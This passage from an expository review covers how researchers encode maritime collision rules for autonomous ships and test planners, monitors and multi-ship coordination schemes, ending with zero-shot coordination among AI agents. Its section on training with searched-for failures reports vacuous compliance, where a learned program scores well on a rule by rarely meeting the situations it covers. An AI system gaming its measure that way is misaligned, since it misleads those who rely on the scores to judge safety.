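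Krasowski and Althoff prove that a ship can never have more than one of the ordinary duties towards the same vessel. But a ship on a collision course can have none of them, as the angles from the *Kiveli* case show. Each ship was within 5° of the other's bow, too close to dead ahead to count as a crossing, but their courses were 7° from exactly opposite, so they didn't count as head-on either. The real ships were 22 minutes apart, well beyond the look-ahead time. If two ships had the same angles seven minutes apart, the software could choose any manoeuvre until the emergency rule took over. Nobody in the *Kiveli* case argued that no rule applied, though the judges disagreed with the lawyers about which one did.

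### Ranking the duty to stand on last

When duties conflict, Krasowski and Althoff put the emergency rule first, the three give-way rules next and the stand-on rule last. Their reason is that the other vessel may change course and turn a stand-on ship into the give-way vessel, which should then give way.

Pedersen and colleagues at the classification society DNV object that this "may constitute a breach" of Rule 13(d), which requires an overtaking ship to keep clear of the other ship until it is finally past.

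Suppose a faster ship is overtaking A on the starboard side, so A holds its course. The faster ship draws forward, out of A's stern sector and into the sector for crossings, and then turns slightly towards A's track. A's software now classifies the encounter as a crossing, so A gives way. But the faster ship is still required to keep clear. If its crew turns to port to pass behind A while A turns to starboard to pass behind it, the ships turn towards each other.

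Krasowski and Althoff partly solve this problem. Once one of their give-way rules applies, the other two cannot replace it until the collision risk has ended, so an overtaking ship can't reclassify the encounter halfway through its manoeuvre. But this restriction doesn't cover a ship being overtaken, because that ship starts under the stand-on rule. The software also ends the overtaking ship's duty too soon, when the ships are no longer on course to pass too close within seven minutes. This can happen long before the overtaking ship is past the other.

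Pedersen and colleagues do not simulate an overtaking that goes wrong in this way, so the objection rests on the text of the rule. The objection seems right for the overtaken ship. Woerner and colleagues are stricter and treat any switch from overtaking to crossing as a failure. Temporal logic could express that easily by making each ship keep its original role *until* the overtaking ship is past and clear, although somebody would have to choose a number for "clear".

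### Blocking actions that break the rules

Krasowski and Althoff used their formulas to restrict a program that learned to steer through reinforcement learning, by trying actions in simulation and earning or losing points for the results. Before each choice, a checker removed every action that would break the rules from the program's options.

They built 2,000 dangerous two-ship encounters, trained on 70 per cent of them and tested on the rest. They compared the restricted program with one that lost points for risky behaviour around other ships and one that had no information about the rules beyond a penalty for collisions. Each result averages ten training runs:

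| Program | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule information | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Points for following the rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Rule-breaking actions blocked | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

Adding the checker after training worked much less well. The other two programs then stopped colliding, but they reached their goals in only 44 to 48 per cent of encounters, probably because the checker steered them into situations that had been rare in their training. In 49 close encounters taken from a month of real traffic off the US coast, the restricted program again had no collisions or violations and reached its goal 78 per cent of the time.

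The absence of rule violations follows from the design, since the checker and the scorer used the same rules, but the absence of collisions is an experimental result. Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that their emergency manoeuvre minimises risk, because the collision rules do not define what minimising risk would mean. They also assumed perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed, and in the 2,000 constructed encounters the other ship kept nearly the same course and speed.

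### Training on searched-for failures

A program can also score well on a rule by rarely meeting the situation the rule covers. A ship that never crosses another's path always satisfies the rule "If you are crossing, turn to starboard". Logicians call this vacuous compliance. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) tested a program trained on random encounters. It complied in 95.7 per cent of test scenarios, but only 21 per cent of the test scenarios required it to give way, and in those it complied 78.3 per cent of the time.

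They therefore searched for encounters in which the program failed and trained it on them. The search requires a measure of how close a ship came to breaking a rule, not just whether it did. Suppose a ship has to turn at least 20° and stay at least half a mile clear. It turns 26° and never comes closer than 0.7 miles, so it has 6° and 0.2 miles to spare. Müller and colleagues make such margins comparable by converting them to time. At the maximum turning rate and speed in their simulation, turning 6° takes about 7 seconds and travelling 0.2 miles takes about 25. The smaller figure is the margin for the whole rule, and a negative margin means the ship has broken it.

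The search program varied how the other ship steered and changed speed, looking for the smallest margin. The other ship still had to obey its own duties, so that any failure was the learner's fault. Each round of training added 16 new encounters to a pool of up to 1,024. Müller and colleagues tried three search methods, which gave similar results:

| Measure | Trained on random encounters | Trained on searched-for failures |
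|---|---|---|
| Compliance when required to give way, random tests | 78% | 89–90% |
| Compliance when required to give way, searched-for tests | 36% | 72–73% |
| Reached its goal, random tests | 75% | 44–47% |

The result on random tests is more convincing because the new programs did better on the kind of encounter that the other program had trained on. The tests found by search came from the pools used to train the new programs, which gave those programs an advantage. Even the better programs broke the rules in about one in ten of the random encounters in which they had to give way. Müller and colleagues suggest combining this training with a checker like the one from 2024.

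Compliance made the new programs reach their goals far less often. They made wider turns, partly because the ships had to stay 1,800 metres apart, whereas the 2024 formula required two ship lengths. If A began its turn 2 miles from B, it would have to turn about 59° to stay 1,800 metres away. For ships 100 metres long, the minimum turn of 20° would satisfy the 2024 formula. Both versions use the same look-ahead time and minimum turn, so changing the clearance alone can nearly triple the turn.

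### Monitoring when the future is uncertain

Both projects took place in simulation, where the software knew the other ship's exact position. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a monitor on model ships in a laboratory pool. A 1-metre model tugboat had to detect a head-on or crossing encounter with a 2.6-metre drillship and move out of the way, in still water and in waves about 3 centimetres high.

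An ordinary monitor predicts a single path for the other ship and checks that path against the formula. Dietrich and colleagues instead calculated a region containing most of the places the ship might be over the next 2.5 seconds. They drove the ship across the pool about 100 times and measured how far the water pushed it off its expected path, then used those measurements in a simulation to calculate the regions. The tugboat turned away if any movement within the region would create an encounter.

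They compared this monitor with an ordinary temporal-logic monitor and with one based on the time to the closest point of approach, which is a common choice for autonomous ships. Each monitor faced 40 encounters. Multiplying the published rates by the number of encounters gives these totals:

| Monitor | Encounters missed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible paths | 0 | 0 |
| Single predicted path | 5 | 5 |
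| Time to closest approach | 1 | 1 |

Allowing for uncertainty clearly helped the temporal-logic monitor. Its advantage over the simpler time-based monitor was one collision in 40, which could be chance. But Dietrich and colleagues also found that the time-based monitor sometimes reacted too early or too late. Their regions captured about 95 to 97 per cent of simulated movements, so the monitor can still miss an unusual one. In simulation, increasing the look-ahead time from 10 to 20 seconds made the tugboat turn away after an average of 4.0 seconds instead of 6.8.

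This version also widened the limits for a head-on meeting from 5° to 10°, so ships approaching at the same angles as the *Kiveli* and the *Afina I* would count as meeting head-on.

### Where the numbers belong

All these projects had to put figures on words like "early" and "nearly ahead", and they chose different ones. An annex to the collision rules could set common thresholds for software. The rules already have four annexes, and the one on lights gives exact angles. Woerner and colleagues make the more modest suggestion that IMO could use their metrics to inform regulation, with settings adjusted to local custom.

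The best argument for common figures is that two ships can each follow their own limits and still surprise each other. Pedersen and colleagues give example limits for a stand-on vessel, which may manoeuvre once the other ship is seven minutes from the closest point of approach and must do so at five minutes. Suppose the stand-on vessel, B, uses those limits and the give-way vessel, A, uses the parameters from 2024. A's duty to give way begins at seven minutes, just when B becomes free to manoeuvre. A then has more than two minutes to complete its turn, and during that time both ships can manoeuvre without breaking their own rules. The ban on port turns in Rule 17(c) makes a collision less likely, but B may still manoeuvre while A is counting on it to hold its course.

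The opposite approach leaves the law as it is and makes the software precise and open to inspection. Verma, Varghese and colleagues turn the rules and leading court decisions into a ranked list of conditions in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*. The software works down the list, starting with whether there is immediate danger, and records every rule it applied or set aside. After a collision, a court could read the record and see why the ship turned. The paper demonstrates the method on three worked scenarios, which show that it can produce a reasoned answer but not that it would keep a ship safe.

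The law stays flexible this way, but the software still uses fixed numbers. Verma and colleagues divide the horizon into 32 sectors and assign 13 of them to overtaking. If the sectors are equal, they cover about 146°, compared with 135° in Rule 13. An outsider can find this mismatch because the conditions are written out, and it would be harder to find in a trained neural network. But a crew on another ship can't inspect the code during an encounter. Court decisions can also be overturned, and any software that had encoded the two lower courts' rulings on the Jebel Ali collision would have needed an update when the Supreme Court reversed them.

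Seafarers have shown little support for putting fixed numbers in the rules, and the deck officers surveyed by Hannaford and colleagues overwhelmingly rejected a minimum turn angle. A single limit would not suit every ship, and developers may design software to barely exceed a published minimum, so a 20° threshold could produce many turns of 21°.

A certification standard for autonomous ships might avoid most of these problems. It could set common thresholds for each type of ship and area without binding human crews or the courts, and regulators could revise it without amending a treaty. It would need to cover both when the give-way vessel must act and when the stand-on vessel may act, because setting those two times separately causes the clash between A and B.

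### What a compliant ship can still get wrong

Some of the formulas are much weaker than the rules they represent. Rule 6 requires a safe speed and lists about a dozen things to consider, including visibility, traffic and stopping distance. In the 2024 version, any speed from zero to the ship's maximum counts as safe. Pedersen and colleagues improve on this by lowering the limit in poor visibility, heavy traffic or water close to shore. The 2024 formula for standing on covers only the ship's course, so a ship that slowed down sharply would still satisfy it. The controller built from the formula does hold the ship's speed, but a tester who used the formula alone would miss that fault.

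The same gap affects readability. The 2024 test for a sufficient turn adds up all the turning since the encounter began, so four turns of 5° count as much as one of 20°, even though Rule 8(b) warns against a series of small turns. The controller is again stricter than the formula, because it makes the whole 20° turn within 40 seconds. Pedersen and colleagues avoid this problem in their own test by counting only the first turn in a series.

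Their test has a different problem. In one simulation, a ship meets one vessel head-on while a second crosses from port, so it must turn for the first and hold its course, or "stand on", for the second. If the ship just turns to starboard, it passes too close behind the crossing vessel and gets the lowest possible score for standing on. If it turns in a full circle and then to starboard, it passes on every rule and gets the highest possible score for standing on. The circle may well be safer, but an officer on the approaching vessel would see a ship circle for no obvious reason and could reasonably suspect a steering failure.

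Good seamanship is harder to write down. Verma and colleagues report that officers describe it as awareness of the whole traffic situation and cooperation that keeps it stable, sometimes at odds with a literal reading of the rules. Woerner and colleagues note that small craft customarily stay out of the way of large merchant ships, even when the rules require the large ship to keep clear. Software programmed only with the rules would not predict this. Scoring software can also count good seamanship as a violation. If it used only a ship's track, it would deduct marks from a stand-on vessel that slows to pick up a pilot, which the courts allow. Woerner and colleagues say that modelling what a ship would have done without the encounter needs further work.

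Some omissions are easier to test for. Woerner and colleagues recommend trials in a current strong enough to make a ship's heading differ from its course over the ground. That way, software that confuses the two will misjudge a head-on meeting during the trials, before it is certified.

Developers could also add a formula for readability, requiring that whenever a ship gives way, an observer must be at least 95 per cent sure of it within a set time. In the earlier example, the officer expects turns of about 30° and sees the other ship's heading wander by about 5°. After a 20° turn, the officer would be more than 99 per cent sure that the ship was giving way. After the 13° turn that avoids a deduction in the scoring program, the officer would be about 8 per cent sure. The weak point is the model of the officer, which developers would have to base on how real crews respond to these manoeuvres.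 None of the experiments described here put a human watch officer on the other ship.

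## Planning around ships whose choices are unknown

A formula can settle what a ship's own software must do, but not what the other ship will do next. The planner, the part of the software that picks a course and speed, therefore has to make an assumption. It can assume that the other ship will hold its course, that it will obey the collision rules, that it may do anything it physically can, or that it will respond to the planner's own manoeuvre. All four assumptions can fail, some by placing too much trust in the other ship and others by making the planner's own ship keep stopping or turning for no good reason.

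### Ruling out velocities

The simplest assumption is that the other ship will keep its present course and speed. In the velocity-obstacle method, which makes this assumption, the planner considers every combination of speed and direction its own ship could take and rules out those that would bring the ships too close.

Let **p** be B's position relative to A, and suppose A takes up velocity **a** while B keeps velocity **b**. Seen from B, A then moves with velocity **a** − **b**. While the ships are approaching, A will pass closer than a chosen distance *R* if **a** − **b** points within an angle α of the direction of **p**, where

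sin α = *R* / |**p**|

On a chart of A's possible velocities, the forbidden ones form a cone called the velocity obstacle. When several ships are nearby, the planner draws a cone for each and looks for a velocity outside all of them.

In the usual crossing, A heads north and B, 6 miles to the north-east, heads west, both at 12 knots. If A must pass at least 1 mile clear of B, α is 9.6°.

| A's new velocity | Closest approach (miles) | Result |
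|---|---|---|
| North at 12 knots (no change) | 0 | Ruled out: too close |
| 20° to port at 12 knots | 1.04 | Ruled out: crosses ahead of B |
| North at 17 knots | 1.02 | Ruled out: crosses ahead of B |
| 20° to starboard at 12 knots | 1.04 | Allowed |
| North at 8 knots | 1.18 | Allowed |

The cone alone rules out only the first velocity, and the collision rules remove the next two. Velocities on one side of the cone pass the other vessel to the left, and those on the other side pass it to the right. Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues (2011) used this distinction in *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles*. When their boat is overtaking, meeting another head-on or giving way in a crossing, the planner bars the side that would leave the other vessel to starboard. For overtaking, this is stricter than Rule 13, which lets a ship pass on either side.

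The calculation took about a millisecond on the boat's computer, and the planner repeated it every second. Noisy sensor readings could then switch a rule on and off from one second to the next and make the boat weave, so Kuwata and colleagues kept a rule in force until its conditions had gone unmet in several checks in a row. They note that this also makes the boat's decision more obvious to people on other vessels.

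The method can still produce manoeuvres that are hard to read. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) selects the permitted velocity closest to the one the ship would otherwise have. In the crossing above, A would turn about 10° and slow from 12 knots to just under 10. It would clear B by a mile, but B's officer would have to notice these small changes in course and speed. A planner of this kind needs a separate minimum for the size of the turn.

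The assumption that the other ship will carry straight on fails whenever that ship manoeuvres. Replanning every second helps, but if both ships use the same method, each plans a detour without expecting the other to make one too.

### Trusting the rules, or trusting nothing

A planner can instead assume that the other ship will follow the collision rules. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic this way. Its give-way ships wait for a set reaction time after an encounter begins, and in a crossing they then follow waypoints that take them to the right and behind the other ship. Such traffic is useful for testing, but a planner tuned to it will rely on real crews to act as promptly. The freighter that Captain Nibbs met never altered course, and software that relied on it to give way would have kept its own course and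 collided with it.

In the position paper *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety*, Clement, Dubromel and colleagues (2024) argue that the rules are fairly easy to implement where every vessel is uncrewed. The difficulty comes from human navigators, who sometimes depart from the rules to avoid what they see as a danger. They also warn that someone who knew exactly how an autonomous ship would react could divert it, or a whole fleet, from its course. They report no such attack, but a small boat that repeatedly placed itself on an autonomous ship's starboard bow could divert the ship steadily to the right.

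The opposite approach is to assume nothing about the other ship's choices and keep clear of everywhere it could reach. This guards against an inattentive crew, but the area to avoid grows quickly the further ahead the planner looks. At 12 knots a ship covers 0.6 miles in three minutes. In a channel half a mile wide, any oncoming ship would block the whole width for a planner looking three minutes ahead, although ships routinely pass each other safely in such channels.

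Patil and colleagues widen the cones to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and speed. If no permitted velocity remains, their planner stops the ship. Stopping is not always safe, because other crews may be counting on the ship to hold its speed, and a stopped ship can still be hit.

Developers usually limit this excess caution by looking only a short time ahead, as in Krasowski and Althoff's three-minute emergency test, or by shrinking the region to cover only the more likely movements, as Dietrich and colleagues did. Both methods again rely partly on the other ship behaving as expected, though less than a planner that assumes it will travel in a straight line.

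### Inferring what another ship is doing

Software can also infer the other ship's intentions from its track. *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022) introduced a dynamic Bayesian network for this, a set of linked probabilities that the software updates during the encounter. The starting probabilities depend on things an observer can see, such as the location and the ships' relative size.

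Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction*, extended the network. It describes the encounter from the other ship's side, using unknowns such as these:

- which kind of encounter that ship's crew thinks it is in
- whether the crew means to follow the rules
- how early it thinks a ship should act, and what passing distance it considers safe
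- whether it is acting in some way the model does not cover.

At each step, the software enters measurements such as changes of course and speed, the predicted passing distance and the side on which the ships will pass. It then raises the probability of intentions that fit those measurements and lowers the rest. Next it generates possible future tracks for the other ship and calculates how well each one fits the updated intentions. If B turns slightly to port when A expected it to hold its course, the network can estimate how likely it is that B's crew thinks it is overtaking, is ignoring the rules, or considers a smaller passing distance safe.

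The 2025 version also accounts for shallow water and the other ship's next waypoint. A ship that fails to turn to starboard may have a shoal on that side. If its route is about to bend away, its crew may see no need for a special manoeuvre.

Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control*, ran the earlier network on real encounters recorded by AIS. They first measured how early ships tend to manoeuvre and how close they pass, so that the model could detect unusual behaviour. It could distinguish a ship that failed to give way from one that turned in the wrong direction, and could also detect when the wrong ship gave way. It was weaker at detecting when an encounter had begun. The 2025 version assumes that the start of the encounter is known, as is the other ship's next waypoint, which standard AIS reports do not reliably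 supply.

The network also treats a crew's intentions as fixed for the whole encounter, a simplification that matters for safety. The *Alleghany*'s crew had no intention towards the *Pomaron* until somebody noticed the ship, and then they turned at full speed.

A planner might also manoeuvre to learn what another vessel intends. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) describes a planner that favours movements likely to reveal on which side another vessel means to pass. This could resolve a stand-off between small craft in crowded water. It suits a stand-on vessel badly, because a small exploratory turn breaks the duty to hold course and gives the other crew a new movement to interpret.

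### When an autonomous stand-on vessel should act

If A hasn't turned, that is also evidence that it won't give way, and the evidence gets stronger as the ships get closer. Suppose B's software starts with a 90 per cent probability that A will give way, and has information on how early ships normally turn when they do. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, but the distances are calculated from the usual crossing. The last column shows how far apart the ships would pass if B alone made an instantaneous 60° turn to starboard.

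| Minutes before collision | Distance apart (miles) | Share of giving-way ships that would have turned by now | Chance that A will still give way | Clearance from B's own turn (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.2 | 20% | 88% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 60% | 78% | 1.4 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 90% | 47% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 98% | 15% | 0.6 |

At ten minutes, B should hold its course, since A will probably still turn. At seven minutes, B has strong reason to turn to starboard, because most ships in A's position would have turned by then and waiting another three minutes would nearly halve the clearance. B's turn does no harm if A then turns to starboard after all.

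Du and colleagues (2020) address this choice of timing with an alert for stand-on ships. They want the alert to reflect the ship's available manoeuvring margin, meaning the space and time it still has to take avoiding action. Rymarz (2007), in *The Determination of a Minimum Critical Distance for Avoiding Action*, likewise argues that the officer on watch should know the minimum distance for each approach, which depends mainly on the relative bearing.

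For the last stage, when the stand-on vessel must act, a Nautical Institute rule of thumb recommends acting no later than the time the ship needs to travel six of its own lengths, which is about three minutes for a 250-metre ship at 16 knots. *What are the duties of a stand-on vessel?* (2019), a poster from the marine insurer Gard, cites this recommendation but adds that it may be uncomfortably close.

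Krasowski and Althoff's emergency trigger has a similar three-minute horizon, but it depends on where the other ship *could* go, not on whether its crew is failing in a duty. It can therefore go off for a ship that would have passed safely, and still leave little room when a collision is coming. At three minutes, B's 60° turn would open a gap of only about 0.4 miles. Software for a stand-on vessel also needs an earlier trigger, based on evidence that the other ship is not giving way, and it should sound the five-blast signal in the middle stage.

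### Planning for both ships at once

The remaining assumption is that the other ship will respond. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a planner that each boat uses to compute its own track and a matching one for its neighbour.

Ten times a second, the boat's computer estimates where the neighbouring boat is heading by projecting its present velocity forward. It then simulates about a thousand combinations of movements for the two boats over the next ten seconds. Each combination receives penalties for collisions, slow progress and breaking the head-on or crossing rule. The computer averages the combinations, giving far more weight to those with low penalties, and carries out only the first instant of its own boat's resulting plan. The neighbour may move differently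 from the plan, so the next calculation starts from what it actually did.

In simulations on maps of Amsterdam's canals, Trevisan and colleagues compared this planner with a version that predicted every other boat would hold its course. The boats exchanged no goals or plans.

| Simulated encounters | Planning for both boats | Expecting the other to hold course |
|---|---|---|
| Two boats head-on, 100 runs | All completed, no violations | 92 completed, 6 collisions, 2 deadlocks, 48 violations |
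| Two boats crossing, 100 runs | All completed, no violations | 98 completed, 2 collisions, 11 violations |
| Four boats, 60 runs | All completed, 3 violations | 42 completed, 13 collisions, 5 deadlocks, 112 violations |

The interaction-aware method completed all 780 runs, including those in which boats shared their goals or a central computer planned for everyone. The failures in the right-hand column are examples of the coordination problem. Each boat planned sensibly on the assumption that its neighbour would go straight, but the neighbour did not. In a quarter of the head-on runs, both boats turned left. In most of the crossings, the boat with right of way slowed down and the other crossed ahead of it. The automatic count recorded only 11 violations in the crossings, so it probably missed some behaviour that a watch officer would have criticised.

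In the physical trials, two boats 0.9 metres long travelled at most 0.3 metres per second on a lake at TU Delft in the Netherlands. All ten head-on encounters and all ten crossings ended without a collision or a rule violation. The boats sent each other their positions and speeds by Wi-Fi instead of detecting them with sensors. In one head-on encounter, both began turning to starboard after two seconds, and by five seconds each planned to do half of the avoiding and predicted that the other would do the rest.

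These trials show that the planner works outdoors, with wind, waves and imperfect positioning, but twenty successes are a small sample. Even a planner that failed 14 per cent of the time would complete twenty trials without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. The ten-second look-ahead also covered only about 3 metres, just over three boat lengths, whereas a loaded cargo ship has to plan much further ahead.

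The larger limitation is that both boats ran the same planner with the same penalties, so each predicted its neighbour well partly because the neighbour made decisions in the same way. A human helmsman, or software from another company, might weigh a detour differently and expect the first boat to make the whole detour. Trevisan and colleagues report that in their earlier work, when a human-piloted vessel disregarded the rules, the planner stopped its boat until the vessel had passed. Stopping is reasonable in a canal but harder for a ship that needs a mile or more to do it.

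### Ranking legal duties without ranking them all

When three or more ships meet, one ship's duties can contradict each other, which complicates planning for all of them. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, October 2026) treats this as a game in which each ship has a partial order of legal concerns, meaning that some pairs of concerns are ranked and others are not. The paper ranks avoiding collisions above both giving way and standing on, as Rule 2 implies. It leaves those two unranked relative to each other because the collision rules do not specify which matters more.

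The method scores how badly each plan breaks each duty. A score of zero means the ship complies, and doing more than the rule requires doesn't improve the score. Plan Y is at least as good as plan X if, for every concern on which Y does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked one.

Suppose A must give way to B and hold its course for C. These scores are invented to show the comparison:

| A's plan | Avoiding collision | Giving way to B | Standing on for C |
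|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Turn 10° to starboard | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Turn 45° to starboard | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both turns are better than holding course, because avoiding a collision outranks the duty to C. Neither turn is better than the other, since each does better on one of the two unranked duties, so both are lawful under this guideline. If a regulator decided that giving way outranks standing on, only the 45° turn would be lawful.

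The software can then extend the rules mechanically from pairs of ships to groups. A ship has separate concerns for every other ship, covering avoiding a collision, giving way and standing on. The software works out which duties apply to each pair, then ranks all the collision concerns above all the others. It does not rank collisions with different ships against each other, because the law favours no particular vessel. A regulator could add Rule 18's order of vessel types, so that a duty to a fishing vessel outranks the same duty to a cargo ship.

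### Why private goals only remove equilibria

As in the coordination game, an equilibrium here is a set of plans, one for each ship, in which no ship would gain by changing only its own plan. The legal equilibria are those in which every ship's only goal is to follow the law. In practice, owners also want their ships to arrive on time and save fuel, and they may not want to reveal how much they care about each.

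Lercher and colleagues allow a ship to add such goals below the legal ones, or to rank duties that the law leaves unranked, but never to reverse a ranking that the law makes. They prove that these additions can remove equilibria but cannot create new ones.

If a set of plans is not a legal equilibrium, at least one ship has a strictly better alternative on legal grounds. Its private goals cannot overturn that preference, so it would still switch, and the plans are not an equilibrium when private goals are included either. The result would not hold if the ship added up points for safety, law and punctuality, because a large enough weight on punctuality could outweigh a legal duty.

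There were 102 legal equilibria in a simulated encounter of three ships, each of which had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. Adding each ship's preference for a short, quick route to its goal reduced these to 17. There were 11 left after one ship ranked giving way above standing on, and 6 after another ranked standing on above giving way. Each step only removed equilibria from the previous set. However, the proof does not guarantee that any will remain, so ships with enough conflicting private rankings could have none to agree on.

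### Belief play

Several equilibria usually remain, so the ships still have to choose the same one. In the protocol that Lercher and colleagues call belief play, every ship knows the law and the manoeuvres available to the others, but not their private goals.

Each ship broadcasts a list of the joint plans that would be equilibria given its own full preferences and only the legal preferences of the others. The ships keep the plans that appear on every list, score them by a public measure of how well everyone complies, and commit to the one with the highest score, using a fixed rule to break ties. If ship A lists plans 1, 2 and 3 and ship B lists plans 2, 3 and 4, they commit to whichever of 2 and 3 scores higher.

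This finds all the true equilibria and no other plans. A ship knows its own goals, so it never proposes a plan it would want to abandon. It assumes only that the other ships will obey the law, so it never leaves out a plan they would all accept. If time runs out early, any plan already on every list is still a true equilibrium. If no plan is on every list yet, the ships can fall back on one that a single ship has proposed. That plan is lawful, but another ship may have a private reason to abandon it.

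A less demanding protocol passes a single joint plan from ship to ship. Each ship replaces its own part with its best response to the rest of the plan, and the process ends when no ship changes its part. The ships don't need any information about each other's options, but they may reach a worse equilibrium and, without further conditions, may never reach one.

### Seven simulated encounters

Lercher and colleagues tested the method on seven encounters of two to four ships. They counted messages for both protocols in four of them.

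| Encounter | Ships | Duties broken | Messages in belief play | Average messages when passing one plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Crossing with a fishing vessel | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 159 | 11.4 |
| Triangle with a fishing vessel | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 | 22 | 11.4 |
| Four ships of mixed types | 4 | 5 | 124 | 17.6 |
| Four-ship "gauntlet" | 4 | 2 | 271 | 16.8 |

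No ships collided. In the triangle, all three turned to starboard and broke their duty to stand on, much as in the roundabout solution to the earlier three-ship conflict. The software certified all 13 violations as "forced", meaning that the ship had no other plan that would comply better with the broken rule without doing worse on a duty of higher or unranked priority.

That certificate is useful to a court or regulator because it gives a reason for each violation that others can check. But the check holds the other ships' plans fixed, so a joint plan might still have satisfied the rule. It also considers only the listed manoeuvres, and a longer list might contain a better one. Since the duties to give way and to stand on are unranked, a ship can justify breaking either by citing the other. In the mixed encounter, one ship broke its duty to give way to a fishing vessel and still received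 a certificate.

The same comparison can identify a defector, a ship that puts its own goals above the law. An auditor checks whether the ship's action was among its best legal responses to what the others did, without needing to know its private goals. In each of four tests, one ship went straight to its destination at full speed, and the check flagged it in three. In the fourth, the ship was the stand-on vessel towards both of its neighbours, so it was required to go straight. According to the paper's abstract, defectors were identified in all tested cases, which is true only if a selfish ship that obeys the law does not count as a defector. Such a ship can still push the group towards the lawful outcome that suits it best.

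Passing one plan around used far fewer messages, but a single attempt missed the best equilibrium in all four encounters. Repeating the process from five to ten different starting plans produced an equally good equilibrium in three encounters. In the fourth, the gauntlet, the result was still slightly worse after twenty starts.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than messaging. The software checked every combination of manoeuvres, up to 164,934 in the largest encounter. With 41 options per ship, as in the triangle, three ships have about 69,000 combinations and six would have nearly 5 billion. The ships also committed to complete tracks before the encounter began. At sea they would need to repeat the process as conditions changed, and every ship would have to run the protocol and reply in time, which a crew with only a radio and a paper chart could not do.

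### Evidence from mixed traffic

For many years, autonomous ships will meet crewed ships that run no such protocol. *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic* (Mahipala, Tran and colleagues, 2026) adapts a system for cooperation between uncrewed vessels to include a crewed one. The software uses a Bayesian network to predict the crewed ship's response instead of exchanging plans with it. This addresses the right problem, but the paper tests the system only in simulation, with a model in place of the crew.

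The studies of AIS records used real ships and real decisions, so they are good evidence on whether software can interpret a track after the event. They cannot show how a crew would have reacted to the software's manoeuvres, because the ships in the records had already completed their own manoeuvres.

Kuwata and colleagues tested their uncrewed boat at 5 to 12 knots against a human-driven 11-metre inflatable in crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. In one head-on test, the human driver went straight ahead and the uncrewed boat avoided the inflatable by turning to starboard, as the rules require. In another test, a vessel crossing from the left failed to give way, and the uncrewed boat avoided a collision by making an emergency manoeuvre once they were close. Its planner had no rule for standing on and no earlier stage for signalling doubt.

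In those tests, the sensors also could not reliably estimate the heading of very slow boats, so the planner did not apply the collision rules to them. Yet the crossing rules applied to the *Alexandra 1* while it was drifting at one or two knots, so a speed cut-off chosen to suit the sensors could make a planner ignore a legal duty. The trials provide little evidence of how an unprepared crew would respond, because they were demonstrations with a few runs of each type and the inflatable was there to create the encounters.

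None of these experiments took place on a merchant ship in ordinary traffic. Commercial projects are moving cautiously in that direction. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports a June agreement to study leaving the bridge of a very large ore carrier unmanned during low-risk parts of ocean voyages. The partners plan to measure how quickly crews respond and use operational data to decide when people should take over. The agreement covers only a concept study, and even a successful voyage under those conditions would provide few of the close crossings and misread encounters in which a planner's assumptions about other crews matter most.

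## AI agents that meet without an agreed convention

Ships' crews from different countries can predict each other because they learned the same collision rules, but AI agents from different developers often have no shared rules. An agent may be very good at a task and still fail with an unfamiliar partner, because it learned the task with partners that shared all its habits. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for coordination between independently built agents at their first meeting. They study it mostly in small games, where they can trace a failure to its cause.

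### How practising with a copy creates a private code

Developers often train cooperative agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. If the two copies find a convention that works, training reinforces it, however arbitrary it is.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how well agents coordinate without an agreed convention in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour and rank. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners, but 2.52 with agents from other training runs of the same method. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood the hint as "play your second card".

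Pairing agents that did not train together is called cross-play. For agents *i* and *j*, the score is:

XP(*i*, *j*) = ½ [*J*(*i*, *j*) + *J*(*j*, *i*)]

*J*(*i*, *j*) is the average joint reward when agent *i* plays the first role and agent *j* the second. A pair's cross-play score is the average of *J*(*i*, *j*) and *J*(*j*, *i*), so each agent plays both roles. An agent's self-play score is *J*(*i*, *i*). Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, explain that when average self-play is much higher than average cross-play, the agents are relying on arbitrary conventions from training. In the Hanabi experiment the gap was more than 21 points.

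Hu and colleagues proposed other-play. During training, each agent's partner sees the game with its interchangeable parts relabelled at random, so a convention that depends on the labels stops working. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers, but strangers who do that match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that a stranger can also single out.

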